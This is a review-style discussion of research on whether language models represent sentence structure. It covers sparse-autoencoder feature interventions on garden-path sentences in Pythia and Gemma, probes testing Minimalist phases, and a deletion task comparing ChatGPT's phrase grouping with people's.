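Garden-path sentences at first suggest a wrong parse. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used them to study left-to-right models without assuming a particular kind of parser. They criticised Eisape and colleagues for relying on a mechanism that a language model is unlikely to encode. They instead first found the parts of the model that affect its predictions, then interpreted those parts.

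One of their openings is "After the politician signed the bill". A comma after it would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make "the bill" the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70m, the smaller of their two models, gave the comma a higher probability. After "The guitarist knew the song", it gave "was" a higher probability than a full stop, so the more probable reading was already the one people tend to miss, in which "the song" is the subject of a new clause.

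To break the model's vectors into interpretable parts, Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a vector x as a long list of features f and then reconstruct it as x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few active features, so a single feature is usually easier to interpret than a single neuron. Each autoencoder for Pythia-70m has 32,768 features.

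They estimated how much each feature affects the choice of continuation:

effect ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the feature's activation and m is the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. The formula estimates how much m would change if the feature were switched off. To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged the slope ∂m/∂a over several activation values between 0 and a.

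In Pythia-70m, this picked out 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for those like the one about the guitarist. Most detect a single word, such as "the", and have no obvious connection with either reading. But in the upper layers, some features respond to subjects, some to objects, and some to words that could end a subordinate clause.

Hanna and Mueller then changed these upper-layer features to reverse the model's preference. For the politician sentences, they switched on the subject features at "bill" and switched off the object and end-of-clause features there. They also switched on the end-of-clause features at "signed". The model now preferred "was" to the comma. A similar intervention reversed its preference for the guitarist sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. They had found the features using only 24 sentences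 of each type, but the reversal also worked on a larger set with about 7,950 of each.

This is stronger evidence of use than erasure provides, because a specific change to syntactic features produced the predicted change in the next word. It mostly concerns grammatical roles, though. Roles are related to phrase structure, since the PTB puts an object inside the verb phrase and a subject outside it, but a model could represent roles without representing phrases. The end-of-clause features are closer to constituency because they mark a phrase boundary, but Hanna and Mueller changed them together with the others, so their separate contribution is unclear.

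The selected features are also only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the model's preference remains when only these features and those of the lowest layers are active, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. Pythia-70m scored 0.20 on the guitarist sentences. It scored 3.48 on the politician sentences, which means the preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. Hanna and Mueller attribute the excess to missing features that favour the comma.

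The results for the larger model, Gemma-2-2b, are mixed. The intervention reversed its preference on the politician sentences. On the guitarist sentences, it raised the probability of the full stop only from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. The full stop was then more likely than "was", but some other continuation was probably more likely than either, so the intervention may have disrupted the model's processing more than it changed the reading.

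### Whether probes read the same features

Hanna and Mueller also trained stack probes like those of Eisape and colleagues on Pythia-70m and looked for the features that most affected the probes' output. In layers 3 and 4, which contain syntactic features, 35 to 45% of the features that mattered for the model's choice were among the most influential for the probe. The overlap expected by chance was close to zero. These dependency probes therefore pick up some of the information that the model uses, but miss more than half of the features that matter to its choice.

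When a sentence's opening was ambiguous, features for both readings were active, and the probes gave some probability to each. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models represent both readings at once. The probe results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the probes also gave some probability to the wrong reading when a sentence allowed only one.

A model may also use syntactic features to predict the next word but not to answer questions about a sentence. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma-2-2b complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked questions like "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The right answer is no, because someone else fed the boy. The model answered 71 to 83% of such questions correctly, depending on the sentence type. However, the features behind its answers barely overlapped with those that had affected its next-word predictions, and changing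 the next-word features made little difference to its answers. Many of the features behind the answers just favoured "Yes" or "No".

### Clause structure in Minimalist syntax

Chen and Chin test for phases, which are units in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist syntax. A phase is a part of a sentence that becomes closed to most grammatical operations once it is complete. In English, one kind is a full clause (CP), such as "he ate" in "I think he ate". Another (vP) contains the verb and the position where its subject starts out. A CP corresponds roughly to the PTB's SBAR, but the PTB has no equivalent of vP, so evidence for phases is not automatically evidence for PTB constituents.

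Chen and Chin used their probes for dependency distances to compare the embedded clauses in "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The clause's subject and verb are one dependency link apart in all three, so a probe that recovered only dependency distances should give all three clauses the same distance. The probes gave a longer distance for "expect him to eat" than for "see him eat", and a shorter one for "think he ate". This held in most layers of all 13 models. The differences were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of about 2 to 3.

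The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one. The shorter distance could come from grammatical agreement, since only "he ate" pairs a subject form with a verb in the past tense. Chen and Chin ran a control that used "expect" with both kinds of clause, which rules out the main verb's meaning as an explanation but not agreement.

To deal with agreement, they left the words of the sentence unchanged. While a model processed "What did she expect him to eat?", they replaced its vector for "expect" with the vector for a verb like "think" from a matched question. If this made the clause more like the one in "think he ate", "him" and "eat" should move closer together, and "what" and "him" should move further apart. Swapping the verbs the other way should have the opposite effect. As a control, they swapped verbs that take the same kind of clause.

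All four predicted changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. If the direction of each change were random, fewer than one model would show all four on average. The changes were typically between 0.2 and 0.6, while the control swaps changed the distances by less than 0.1 in 11 models. The count of 8 is somewhat high because Chen and Chin used the strongest significant effect from up to three neighbouring layers. Models from the same family are also unlikely to be independent.

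The distances might also have changed because the new verb doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, as in the ungrammatical "think him to eat". The control swaps don't create such a mismatch. But a general reaction to odd sentences should change the distances in the same direction whichever verb replaces the other, and in most models the two swaps changed them in opposite directions.

In the other five models, at least one distance moved the wrong way, and Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for this. Phase theory also doesn't by itself predict anything about distances between vectors, so Chen and Chin had to assume that words in the same completed phase have more similar representations. A simpler reading is that the main verb's vector carries information about the kind of clause that follows, and that this information affects later words. That reading would require a distinction between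 finite clauses and infinitives, but it wouldn't require phases.

Chen and Chin also measure the intervention's effect on other vectors, not on the words that the model predicts. They therefore distinguish between information that is causally active inside a model and information that affects its behaviour, and leave open whether phrase structure affects the model's behaviour.

### Which words people and models delete

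Behavioural experiments look only at a model's answers. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, gave people and language models a task that is easier if one groups words into phrases. They scored the answers against treebank constituents, so the experiment concerns constituency itself, as does the erasure of phrase starts and ends.

The prompt describes a man called John with a special way of speaking. For "She had an idea", John would say "she had". The participant has to guess what he would say for "We put some orders together". The instructions mention neither phrases nor deleting words. If the answer is "We put together", the participant has deleted "some orders", which is a constituent. If the answer is "We put some", the participant has deleted "orders together", which is not a constituent.

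In the main version, 30 native speakers of English and 30 of Chinese each did 24 tests, with sentences from the PTB and the Chinese Treebank. ChatGPT did 7,200 tests in each language. Both people and ChatGPT deleted complete constituents more often than random deletion would, and still did so when the example deleted constituents of any kind. GPT-4, Claude-3, Gemini-1 and Llama-3 gave similar results.

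How often ChatGPT deletes a constituent depends on the language. On English and Chinese sentences built to have the same structure and word order, it deleted a constituent in 87% of English tests but only 43% of Chinese ones, though the Chinese result was still above chance. People did so in 93% of English tests and 97% of Chinese ones.

The example fits more than one rule, and the rule participants choose also suggests that they use phrase structure. In "She had an idea", the deleted words are a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase. For "They planned for the future", a participant could delete another noun phrase, "the future", or the phrase directly inside the verb phrase, "for the future". In English, both people and ChatGPT tended to delete the phrase directly inside the verb phrase. In Chinese, they more often deleted a phrase of the same category as the one deleted in the example.

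### What the deletions depend on

The published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), adds several controls. One is a GPT-2 model without pretraining, which received word vectors and positions and was trained on the deletion task itself. It needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT's rate in the main version of the task and about 500 to match people's, whereas ChatGPT and the people saw only one. ChatGPT must therefore use something it learned from ordinary text, but the comparison doesn't show that this is a tree representation.

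ChatGPT could have seen the treebank sentences in training or grouped words by meaning. To test these explanations, the researchers used nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still deleted constituents far more often than expected by chance.

A commenter on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) objected that constituents tend to be groups of words that occur together in similar contexts, so a model could pick out likely groups from statistics without representing a whole tree. These sentences don't fully answer that objection, because "the" and a noun so often form a unit that "the retrieval" looks like one even in nonsense.

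ChatGPT's tendency to produce good sentences may also help explain why it deletes whole constituents. Its answers tended to be more grammatical and closer in meaning to the original than people's answers. "They planned" is a better sentence than "They planned for the", so a model that selected deletions only by how good the remaining sentence was would often delete a whole constituent.

Ambiguous sentences are a more demanding test because only meaning shows which strings are constituents. For example, "pasta with clams" is a constituent in "They ate pasta with clams", but "pasta with forks" is not one in "They ate pasta with forks". The researchers used such contrasts and counted how often participants deleted a string that was a constituent under only one reading. If ChatGPT relied on meaning to choose the tree, it should have deleted the string more often when that reading was plausible,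 but it did so slightly less often. Native English speakers showed no significant difference either, although they presumably understood the sentences, so the task may not be sensitive enough to reveal which tree a participant is using.

The researchers also tried to recover whole trees. They paired each test sentence with many examples, which led participants to delete different parts of it, and then built the tree that best accounted for the deleted strings. According to the abstract, this worked for both people and language models. The trees were about as deep and wide as those in the treebanks, and the English trees branched to the right more than the Chinese ones, as they do in the treebanks.

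When ChatGPT was asked directly to parse the sentences, its parses accounted for fewer of its deletions than the recovered trees did. Some of this difference is expected, because the recovered trees were built from deletions. More informatively, the sentences that ChatGPT parsed accurately on request were not reliably the ones whose recovered trees matched the treebank, so its ability to write out a tree is a poor guide to how it groups words in another task.

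The deletion experiments show that phrase-like groups affect what ChatGPT writes, but not which vectors are responsible. Researchers could connect these experiments with probing by running the task on an open model, erasing information about phrase boundaries from its vectors, and checking whether the model starts to delete strings that are not constituents.
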